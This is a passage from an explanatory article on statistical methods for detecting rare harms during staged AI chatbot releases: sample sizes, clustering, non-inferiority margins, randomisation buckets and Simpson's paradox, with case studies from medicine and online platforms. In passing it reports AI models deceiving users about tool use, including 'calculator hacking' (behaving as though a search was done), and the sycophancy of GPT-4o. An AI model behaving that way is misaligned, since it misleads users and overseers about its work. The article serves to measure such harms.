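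The 1% stage is useful for catching large increases in harm. If the new version raised harm tenfold, the company would need only about 2,800 conversations with that version to detect it, which is two days of traffic. So a short stage at 1% followed by a longer one at 10% or more is probably better than a long stage at 1%. A stage should last at least a week, even if traffic would fill the sample in a day, because people ask different things at weekends.

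### Users who come back

Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide in one conversation is more likely than other people to do so in the next. Twenty conversations from one user therefore contain less information than one conversation from each of 20 users. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if conversations by the same user are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all turn out the same way. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample size by the design effect, where m is the number of conversations per user:

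design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 conversations per user and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The required sample almost doubles, from 224,000 to about 437,000 conversations per group, which would take roughly 22,000 users per group. The 1% canary would need about 264,000 conversations on the new version and 26 million in total.

For a rare harm, ρ is roughly the chance that another of a user's conversations is harmful, given that one was. It would be about 0.05 for a chatbot where 7 in every 1,000 users have 5% of their conversations turn harmful and the other users have no harmful conversations. A company should estimate ρ from its own logs, because the design effect depends heavily on it. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ between 0.00 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the design effect for 20 conversations per user is 4.8.

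Users also vary in how much they talk, and Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average number of conversations per user in the formula makes the study too small. Suppose 90% of users have 10 conversations and 10% have 110. Users still average 20 conversations each, but a conversation picked at random comes from a user who has, on average, 65. With m = 65, the design effect is 4.2, so the company needs about 940,000 conversations per group.

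Rutterford and colleagues recommend ρ for yes-or-no outcomes except when the proportion is very small, as it is for very rare harms. The alternative is the coefficient of variation, the spread of users' own rates divided by the average rate. Holding it constant assumes that the new version multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, which seems more realistic for a model that handles dangerous topics badly. In the example with 20 conversations per user, using this coefficient instead of ρ raises the requirement from 437,000 to about 516,000.

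Clustering also makes a longer stage a poor substitute for more users. Running the stage twice as long gives 40 conversations per user but raises the design effect to 2.95, so the number of users needed per group falls from about 22,000 to 16,500 instead of halving. However long the stage runs, that number can't fall below n × ρ, or about 11,200.

Some harms take weeks or months to appear, though, and a stage meant to detect them has to last that long, even if it reaches the required number of conversations on the first day. Dependence on a companion chatbot, for example, may take months to develop, so observing a million users for three days won't reveal it.

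### When nothing goes wrong

For the worst harms, a stage will often record no cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing n clean conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a stage records no cases in n conversations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

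Suppose the canary's 135,000 conversations on the new version include no case of serious help with a weapon. The true rate could still be 3 ÷ 135,000, or one in 45,000. On a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, that would be over 200 cases a day.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 1.3% chance of appearing in that canary. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company would need 30 million conversations on the new version. If the chatbot handles 10 million a day and the canary gets 1% of them, that would take 300 days. After full release, the same failure would happen about once a day.

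The 3/n limit is too low if the company isn't looking carefully for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a grader catches only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. Repeat users raise it further, because 135,000 conversations from 7,000 people provide less information than 135,000 independent trials.

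*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to tests before release. With 95% confidence, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. But a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, does little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. It multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. One observed failure is stronger evidence in that comparison than a clean result, and its relative strength grows as the harm gets rarer.

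Testing by skilled attackers can provide more evidence than running more prompts. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts on the one-in-1,000 question. Real campaigns may distinguish safe from unsafe models less reliably, but for harms this rare a developer has to rely mostly on such testing, because waiting for cases in a small stage won't work.

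### Showing that a new version is no worse

The tests so far are for superiority studies, which try to show that one version is better than another. If such a study finds no significant difference, that doesn't show the versions are equally safe. With 500 users, for example, it would almost never detect a difference in a rare harm, even if one existed.

Often the developer wants to switch to a new version because it is cheaper or more capable, and needs to show only that harm doesn't get much worse. This calls for a non-inferiority study. The developer fixes a margin in advance, the largest worsening that will still count as "no worse", and claims success only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect lies below it. If the two versions really are equally harmful, the sample size for a margin M is

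n per group ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² × 2p ÷ M²

At 35 harmful conversations per 100,000, the study needs about 179,000 conversations per group for a margin of 50% and 1.12 million for a margin of 20%. If the new version is actually 10% worse, the study needs 4.7 million per group to pass the 20% margin with the same power.

Developers therefore have a reason to choose a wide margin, and no formula gives the right one. They have to decide how much extra harm the benefit of switching would justify. For a safeguard, the margin must also be smaller than the harm the old safeguard prevents. If a filter cuts harm from 100 to 20 per 100,000, a replacement filter with a margin of 80 could do nothing and still pass. A sensible margin would preserve most of the old filter's benefit.

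Margins also compound when a company replaces its models several times a year. If each model is allowed to be 20% worse than the last, five releases could raise harm 2.5-fold without any of them failing the test. Comparing each release with a fixed reference version, or setting a fixed limit on the harm rate, prevents this.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is a good example of a non-inferiority study with a rare outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, one radiologist read each mammogram, and a second read only those that an AI system had scored as highest-risk. The main outcome was interval cancers,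 which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, they explain that they chose it by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, which fell by 44% with AI. At the comparison group's rate, the margin would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

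Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading was non-inferior because the upper limit was below the margin of 1.20. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, the researchers would call AI superior only if the rate was significantly lower. It wasn't (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

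News reports went further than this. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis in the following years by 12%. The 12% figure is the best single estimate, but the trial didn't establish any reduction. The result does support halving much of the radiologists' reading work without raising interval cancers by more than 20%, at least with this AI system and in a clinic like this one, where nearly all the radiologists were experienced. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial didn't assess overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer.

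The trial was also somewhat lucky, unless AI really does reduce interval cancers. Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. By the approximation above, that holds only if AI prevents about a fifth of interval cancers. If AI made no difference, groups of this size would have had roughly a one in four chance of passing, and the trial would have needed about 223,000 women in each group for 80% power.

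Careless measurement is more dangerous in a non-inferiority study than in a superiority study, because it tends to make the groups look alike, which helps the developer pass. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that random errors in classifying outcomes usually hide effects, and that safety outcomes are especially prone to these errors. The example grader makes a doubling of harm look like a 24% rise, so with enough data, a model twice as harmful as its predecessor would pass a 25% margin.

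### Where the baseline rate comes from

These calculations all need the old version's rate of harm before the stage begins. This rate usually comes from grading a sample of logs, which should be recent because misbehaviour rates drift even when the model stays the same. Ordinary safety tests are a poor substitute because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble.

A developer may also want to forecast how often the new version will misbehave, to decide which harms to watch and how large a change to plan for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, use software to remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next answer, and AI graders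 label it. The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour is the share of answers that show it. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

The forecasting method was tested on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the test covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

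Some categories are always much more common than others, which makes that correlation less impressive. Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. Among the categories of forbidden content whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of 13 (54%). Adding the other kinds of misbehaviour brought the simulation's accuracy to 84%. Including smaller changes in forbidden content, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases, against 16 of 27 for the existing tests.

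The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance:

- The simulation would beat the simple assumption that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The data didn't support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories, and it tended to lose where rates had hardly changed.
- The simulation would beat the existing tests. It was better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047).
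- No new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers. The data were consistent with this. The researchers found none in about 700,000 answers.

The researchers got the second result with a method they improved after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. They corrected errors in the inputs after they had looked, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The forecasts they registered before release gave p = 0.13 on the same comparison.

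For planning a study, last month's logs are about as good a guide to the rates of most harms as a simulation. A simulation is more useful for harms whose rates are about to change a lot. This table shows the forecast and observed rates for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 answers, and how many answers per group a study would need at each rate to detect a 50% rise, before allowing for clustering.

| Category | Forecast rate | Observed rate | Answers per group, from forecast | Answers per group, from observed rate |
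| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 85,000 | 71,000 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 215,000 | 124,000 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 313,000 | 201,000 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 million | 2.1 million |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 6.0 million | 1.7 million |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 4.6 million | 223,000 |

The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. A company that planned around the calculator-hacking forecast would have run a larger study than it needed. The error on self-harm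 is smaller but more worrying, because it would have made the study too small.

A company can protect a study from a wrong baseline estimate by deciding in advance how many harmful conversations to collect, instead of how many conversations in total. In the 35 to 52.5 example, it could continue until graders have confirmed 196 cases across two equal groups. If harm is rarer than expected, the stage takes longer.

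Simulation has limits as a baseline. The sample left out business customers, people who had opted out of data use and conversations with attached files. Simulation also covers one answer at a time, so it can't show how users respond over the following days. And it's hard to replay the work of an AI agent that edits files or calls other software. For that, OpenAI had another model imitate the software's responses. When that model had records of the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

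Organisations without their own conversation logs can start from public ones. Replaying WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough for a first guess at the sample size, though the evidence covers only OpenAI's models.

### Getting more out of the same traffic

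When the required sample is too large, the developer can try to reduce the noise. One method uses each user's record from before the stage. If a user already had several harmful conversations last month, a few more this month say little about the new version. The analyst subtracts the part of the outcome that the earlier record predicts:

adjusted outcome = Y − θ × (X − average X)

Here X is the user's rate of harm before the stage, and θ is the slope from regressing Y on X. Adjusting for X multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a user's earlier and later rates. Rutterford and colleagues call the outcome's earlier value arguably the strongest factor for reducing ρ. If users' habits are stable and each user has 20 conversations per period, then with ρ = 0.05, r is about 0.51 and the required sample falls by about a quarter, from 437,000 to 322,000 conversations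 per group. With ρ = 0.01 it falls by only about 3%.

The method can't help with new users, because they have no earlier record. Adjusting for something the new version can change, such as how much people chat during the stage, is a more serious problem. If the new version keeps distressed users talking for longer, that adjustment removes part of the harm the company is trying to measure.

When labelling is the bottleneck, the developer can label more conversations from risky contexts and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations touch on topics such as weapons or self-harm, and these contain 28 of the 35 harmful conversations in every 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of these risky conversations. The developer instead labels 20,000 risky conversations and 80,000 others, and finds about 560 harmful ones among the risky and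 6 among the rest. It then gives each risky conversation a weight of 1,000/20,000 = 0.05 and each of the others a weight of 99,000/80,000 ≈ 1.24. The weighted total is still 35 per 100,000, but its variance is about 3.5 times smaller than with a random sample.

That would reduce the labels needed to detect the 50% rise from 224,000 to about 64,000 per group. But the company would still need about 1.3 million conversations per group to find enough risky ones, so oversampling reduces the grading work but doesn't shorten the experiment. Without the weights, the estimated harm rate would be 16 times too high.

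The main danger is that the list of risky contexts reflects past failures. In the example, a fifth of the estimated harm depends on six conversations, so a new problem in ordinary chats would be hard to detect. Calculator hacking probably wouldn't have been on any such list. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for very rare failures, but they warn that it won't be enough if a new model's abilities create failures that old prompts don't trigger.

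The developer can also count something more common than the harm, such as borderline answers. If borderline answers are ten times as frequent as harmful conversations and also rise by 50%, the study needs a tenth of the sample. But borderline answers have to change by nearly the same percentage as the harm. If harm rises by 50% and borderline answers rise by only 10%, the developer needs about 471,000 conversations per group, twice as many as counting the harm directly would take. If borderline answers don't change at all, the study will miss the harm, however large it is.

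Breast screening has already had this problem. Tomosynthesis, a newer form of X-ray imaging, finds more cancers at screening than ordinary mammography, but Lång and colleagues say researchers haven't convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. In their own trial of screening with AI, they used the number of cancers found at screening as an early safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled. They could have halted the trial if detection with AI had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women, against an expected 5 without it. The detection rate with AI was 6.1 per 1,000, so they continued the trial and counted interval cancers for another two years.

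## Randomising users through the stages

The sample sizes above assume that users on the new version differ from users on the old one only by chance. A staged release has to keep this true as the new version's share grows from 1% to 100% of users, often over several weeks while engineers make fixes.

### Assigning users to buckets

The software first gives each user a number from 0 to 999, called a bucket:

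bucket = hash(salt + user identifier) mod 1000

A hash function turns any text into a large number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same text. The salt is a label for this particular release, such as "march-model", and "mod 1000" means the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Because the sum gives the same answer every time, the company doesn't need to store a list of who is in which group. The company then decides which buckets get the new version:

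| Stage | Buckets on the new version | Buckets on the old version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0–9 | 10–999 |
| 10% | 0–99 | 100–999 |
| 50% | 0–499 | 500–999 |
| Full release with a 5% holdback | 0–949 | 950–999 |

Each stage adds buckets and removes none, so nobody who has the new version goes back to the old one. Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, call this the "no going back" constraint and note that most technology companies follow it to keep the product consistent for users. The constraint also helps measurement, because at the 50% stage the people in buckets 500–999 have never used the new version.

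Next, the software logs each user's exposure, meaning the moment when the version could first make a difference. The same code should do this in both groups, for example when a user opens a conversation and before either model answers. The log needs both the assigned version and the version that answered, since some conversations may go back to the old model when the new one is overloaded. The analyst should leave those users in the new group, because moving them would attribute to the old model the conversations that the new one couldn't handle.

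Before anyone looks at harm, the analyst checks that the group sizes match the plan. If a million users are split evenly, chance typically moves each group by about √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500 users. A split of 500,400 to 499,600 is normal, but 503,000 to 497,000 is six standard errors off and almost certainly means a fault. For example, the new version might crash in very long conversations before it writes the log. A shortfall of 3,000 people could matter because, if 35 users in every 100,000 come to harm, a full group would contain only 175 cases, and people who talk to a chatbot for hours could account for a large share of them. The company has to find the fault because no adjustment can recover outcomes it never recorded.

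### Conversations, users and accounts

A company could randomise each conversation instead of each user. Each person would then use both versions, so differences between people would largely cancel, and the study would avoid most of the extra sample size that repeat users require. In the running example, it would need about 224,000 conversations per group instead of 437,000.

When a company randomises by conversation, one conversation can affect the next. Suppose the new version encourages a user's delusion on Monday and the crisis comes on Wednesday, in a conversation assigned to the old version. If delayed harms fall on either version equally often, the comparison misses them. Memory across conversations makes this worse. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy more severe. Randomising by conversation suits narrow questions, such as whether a filter catches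 a dangerous answer, but a company that wants to know whether people come to harm should randomise by user.

Penda Health, a clinic network in Nairobi, faced a similar problem when it tested AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. During the study, the share of visits whose first warning was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes. If Penda had randomised visits instead, the same clinicians would have carried that learning into their visits without the tool, and the comparison would have understated its effect. But randomising clinicians gave Penda only 106 units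 instead of about 40,000. With so few, chance can leave the groups uneven, and one of the city's three regions accounted for 43% of visits with the tool but 34% of visits without it.

Accounts are a poor stand-in for people. One person may have a work account and a personal one in different groups, and one business account may serve thousands of staff who share prompts and answers. For business customers it makes sense to randomise the whole account, though this leaves far fewer units. Tests of safeguards are also distorted by people who try to get round them. If a filter blocks someone's requests, they can open a second account, which at the 50% stage has an even chance of being in the group without the filter. The harm they cause there is counted in the comparison group, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. Statisticians use the term interference when one unit's treatment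 affects another unit's outcome.

### What each stage is for

In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) studied how LinkedIn widened its releases when the company was running over 5,000 experiments a year. An average release went through four stages of about six days each, and engineers spent nearly as long at 5% of users (6 days) as at 50% (6.5 days). Xu and her colleagues think this is a mistake, because the stages below 50% are for catching disasters and the 50% stage is for measuring the effect. They think a team should leave the earlier stages as soon as the risk looks small.

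If a share q of users gets the new version and both groups have similar rates, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest at 50%. Over the same number of days, a 1% stage has about 25 times the variance of a 50% stage. Running a small stage for longer helps only a little. One week at 10% gives a much narrower confidence interval than two weeks at 5%, although most of the LinkedIn staff Xu and colleagues asked thought the two weeks were more likely to give a significant result.

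They recommend spending at least a week at 50%, because a single day over-represents heavy users and some effects of a new design wear off once people get used to it. Some teams pause again at 75% to check that their servers can handle the load, which should take a day or less.

LinkedIn's rules for leaving the early stages don't suit rare harms. Its software allows up to a 20% chance of widening a release whose risk is above the limit, and recommends widening anyway if the data are still inconclusive after seven days. Those rules are reasonable for clicks, but a 1% stage of a chatbot with a million conversations a week produces only three or four harmful conversations in seven days, so the release would nearly always widen on inconclusive data.

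### Holdbacks and what they cost

After full release, the company can keep a small random group, such as buckets 950–999, on the old version as a holdback. It can then compare the two versions over the same period to measure effects that take months to appear, such as dependence on a companion chatbot.

A holdback is an inefficient way to measure anything else. Suppose the new version cuts harm from 35 to 28 per 100,000 conversations on a chatbot with a million conversations a week. A 5% holdback would need about 12 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, during which the old version would cause about 41 harmful conversations that the new one would have prevented. Allowing for repeat users would at least double both figures. A 50% stage would have the same chance of detecting the reduction in two weeks, but it would lead to about 70 such conversations because half the users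 would be on the old version.

The company also has to keep the old model running and secure, and any improvement to the old model changes the baseline for the comparison. Xu and colleagues saw teams at LinkedIn leave holdbacks running for a long time and then end them without learning anything. They advise running a holdback only when there is a specific reason to expect the effect to change over time. If the 50% stage has already shown that a safeguard against serious harm works, it would be hard to defend withholding it from anyone.

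### Why adding the stages together can mislead

Suppose a company gives a new version to 1% of a million users in stage A and to 50% of a million users in stage B. During stage B, a news story makes dangerous questions more common, and the rate of harm doubles among users of both the old and new versions.

| | New version | Old version | New compared with old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage A | 80 of 10,000 (0.8%) | 9,900 of 990,000 (1.0%) | 20% lower |
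| Stage B | 8,000 of 500,000 (1.6%) | 10,000 of 500,000 (2.0%) | 20% lower |
| Added together | 8,080 of 510,000 (1.58%) | 19,900 of 1,490,000 (1.34%) | 19% higher |

The new version is 20% safer in each stage but looks 19% more harmful in the totals, because 98% of its users come from the bad period, compared with 34% of the old version's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, Microsoft's experimenters found that gradual widening makes it easy to pick the wrong winner this way.

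To repair the estimate, the analyst compares the groups within each stage and then averages the differences, weighting each stage by its share of all users in the test:

effect = Σ (users in stage ÷ all users) × (new rate − old rate)

Here both stages have a weight of one half, so the effect is 0.5 × (0.8 − 1.0) + 0.5 × (1.6 − 2.0) = −0.3 percentage points. The same weights give average rates of 1.2% for the new version and 1.5% for the old, which is the correct 20% reduction.

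Levin (2021), in *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations*, simulated the error for the review site Yelp. In the simulation, customers asked for quotes 15% of the time in winter and 30% in spring, whichever version of the page they saw. The new version's share of customers rose from 10% to 50% between the seasons. Pooling the two seasons gave quote rates of 20.4% for the old version and 27.5% for the new one. Weighting by stage gave 22.5% for both.

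Levin also tried a regression with one term for the version and one for the stage, and found that it performed about as well. That is true when the effect is the same size in every stage, as it was in those simulations. In the table above, the effect varies by stage, because a 20% reduction is 0.2 points in stage A and 0.4 in stage B. The regression weights each stage by its number of users times q(1 − q), so stage B gets 96% of the weight and the estimate is −0.39 points, compared with −0.30 when weighting by users. Both estimates are valid, but they measure different averages of the effect, and the analyst should choose between them before seeing the data. The regression is also more precise. Weighting by users gives half the weight to stage A, which has only 80 harmed users on the new version, and this makes the standard error about 0.047 points, nearly twice that of stage B alone.

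Using only the final stage also avoids the paradox, but in some designs it introduces another bias. If the software assigns users on their first visit during the rollout and never moves them, the final stage assigns only those who hadn't visited during earlier stages, and they tend to be infrequent users. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) recommends the weighted average for such cases. With the buckets described above, both halves of the 50% stage contain frequent and infrequent users, so the final stage alone gives a fair comparison.

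### When the version changes between stages

Any method of combining results across stages assumes that the new version stayed the same throughout. Teams often change it between stages, because a large part of the purpose of early stages is to reveal problems to fix. Mao and Bojinov describe a LinkedIn advertising product whose first stage improved most measures but left some small campaigns with unspent budget. The team changed one setting, confirmed in later stages that this had solved the problem, and launched the product.

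Strictly, they say, a changed feature should restart the whole sequence. In practice they let it continue from its current stage, provided that the change doesn't alter the concept or add risk, the team makes it before the 50% stages, and the final version goes through at least one 50% stage. They also describe a variant in which a team makes low-risk changes after a first 50% stage and then repeats that stage.

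It is hard to know that a change to an AI system adds no risk. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update combined several changes, including to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Even a system's speed can matter. In the first month of its rollout, Penda found that AI Consult's warnings reached clinicians too slowly to be useful, and rewrote the code so that they arrived in under three seconds on average.

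It helps to track the exposure stage separately from the measurement period. A release that has passed 10% safely need not go back to 1% because someone corrected a typo in the system prompt. But the measurement period should restart whenever the company changes the model's weights, its prompt or a safeguard's threshold, because earlier outcomes come from a version that users will no longer get. Those outcomes are still useful for estimating the old version's rate of harm and for spotting severe failures.

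Penda more or less worked this way. It adjusted prompts, thresholds and code during an induction period from 30 January to 28 February 2025, then ran its main evaluation from 1 March to 18 April. But in March it began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showing them how they ranked against their peers. The later results therefore measure the tool and the coaching together, and a clinic that installed only the software might see less benefit.

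People who used the first version can carry its effects into the revised one. Mao and Bojinov therefore compare only users who went straight from the old version to the revised one with users who stayed on the old version throughout. In the bucket table, if a fix arrived after the 10% stage, that means comparing buckets 100–499 with 500–999 and leaving out 0–99. When a team repeats the 50% stage with the same people, Mao and Bojinov suggest first putting everyone back on the old version for a cool-down period. But a week's break won't undo months of dependence on a chatbot. Drawing new groups after the break is safer because it spreads any remaining effects evenly between them.

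The same paper estimates the value of the changes made between stages by subtracting the effect in the first stage from the effect in the last. Across 1,065 LinkedIn experiments in 2019, the gain was about 20% of the year's growth in a measure of user engagement (p = 0.068, not quite significant by the usual standard). The method assumes that a version would have had the same effect in either stage, which is a risky assumption when measuring harm. In the stage A and stage B example, the baseline rate doubled, so the method would attribute a 0.2-point improvement to a fix even though no fix was made.

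### Common faults

The most damaging mistake is to change the salt partway through, which randomly reassigns users to new groups. If a company does this between the 10% and 50% stages, half of the early users return to the old version, and one in ten people in the new comparison group has already used the new version. Any lasting harm it caused them is then wrongly attributed to the old version.

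If every release reused the same salt, the same 1% of users would go first each time and be exposed to every failed canary. By the tenth release, they would no longer resemble other users. Each release therefore needs its own salt. The analyst should also compare the two groups' rates of harm in the weeks before the stage, when both were on the old version. A clear difference suggests that an earlier test had lasting effects.

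Companies also forget to log the untreated group. A filter that runs only for treated users may record thousands of blocked conversations for them and none for the control group. Penda avoided this by running AI Consult in shadow mode for the clinicians who didn't have it, recording the warnings they would have seen. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left the problems flagged by red warnings uncorrected only slightly less often than clinicians without it. Penda reviewed the warnings, judged them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring good advice, so it started the coaching.

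Another mistake is to compare volunteers, such as those in the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI planned after the sycophancy episode, with everybody else. Evaluators can avoid this by letting people opt in first and then randomising among them. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) did this on Reddit. The study contacted people after moderators of seven large communities had removed their comments as toxic, then randomly assigned those who consented either to talk with a chatbot designed to change their behaviour or to have no conversation. The comparison is fair, but it applies only to toxic commenters who would agree to take part, and they are probably easier to persuade than the rest.

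### Live randomised tests of safeguards

Few companies have published a randomised live test of a chatbot safeguard, probably partly because of the ethical difficulty with randomising refusals that Kireyev describes. OpenAI's A/B comparison of sycophancy in GPT-5 and GPT-4o is a rare example with numbers, but it tested a whole model rather than a single safeguard. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied real use of a tool that warns people about overconfident or manipulative chatbot answers, but it had 45 users, far too few to measure a rate of harm. The large trials come from neighbouring fields.

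*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users split evenly. The first filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had scored it as likely to break the rules. It cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, because people had often read the comment before anyone reported it. The second filter scored posts automatically as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial found a significant effect on how often people visited, how much they read or what they posted. The first trial enrolled people in five waves, but each wave had a 50/50 split, so pooling the waves did not bias the comparison.

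A company that reported only how much its filter removed would have published the 95% figure and missed the other results. However, the null results are stronger for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. The smallest effect that the trials could reliably detect was 0.02 standard deviations. In the first trial, users wrote an average of about 0.002 offensive posts in a month, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so an effect of that size would change offensive posting by roughly half or more. The trial could have missed a reduction of a fifth.

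An intervention aimed at the writer did better. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a randomised trial on Twitter of a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive post before sending it. People who saw the prompt deleted or revised some of these posts, wrote fewer offensive ones later and received fewer offensive replies. The last effect is interference. If some of the people replying were in the comparison group, the prompt improved that group's behaviour too, and the trial would understate the benefit of showing it to everyone.

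Penda's rollout is the most detailed published test of an AI system meant to prevent errors. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The group with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which means the tool prevented a treatment error in about one of every 14 visits. The reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%, when GPT-4.1 did the rating. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

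A later trial again randomised clinicians, with patients' health as its main outcome. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes among more than 9,600 patients. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. If the two groups were about equal in size, and ignoring the similarity of patients who saw the same clinician, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm. Fewer documented errors may also matter little to patients who would mostly have recovered anyway.

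OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% drop in unsatisfactory responses compared with the August version of GPT-5, but describes no randomised comparison. The company rolled out additional safeguards along with an improved model, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and confounding could account for part of the drop. The drop is large enough that much of it is probably real. Keeping a random 5% of users on the August model for a few weeks would have shown how much, but those users would have kept getting worse answers about suicide.

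## Randomising sites, waves or time periods

Assigning users to versions by bucket gives a fair comparison only if each person's outcome depends only on their own version of the system. In many deployments, it also depends on the versions other people have.

When half the staff of a company get a new AI assistant, the other half read the emails it drafts and reuse the code it writes. Users also share limited capacity, so a model that needs more compute can slow down answers for everyone, and a safeguard that sends risky conversations to human reviewers lengthens the queue for users without the safeguard. A filter can push misuse into the comparison group if blocked attackers switch to second accounts. The victims of a scam or a cyberattack often aren't users, so the developer can't assign them to a group by account.

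### How interference distorts a comparison

All of these are cases of interference. The potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) leave no room for it, because they depend only on the user's own version. A simple extension is Y(z, s), where z is 1 if the user has the new version and 0 if not, and s is the share of the user's colleagues who have it. This gives three different effects:

- The direct effect, Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), is the effect of a user's own version while colleagues' versions stay fixed.
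- The spillover effect, Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0), is the effect of colleagues' versions on a user who still has the old one.
- The total effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), is the effect of moving everyone from the old version to the new one.

A company deciding on full release needs the total effect, but a user-level test at 50% measures the direct effect. Suppose that every 1,000 programmers using the old version of a coding assistant introduce 40 security flaws a month. The new version prevents 10 of these directly. Programmers also reuse each other's code, which prevents up to 8 more, in proportion to the share of colleagues who have the new version. So

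Y(z, s) = 40 − 10z − 8s

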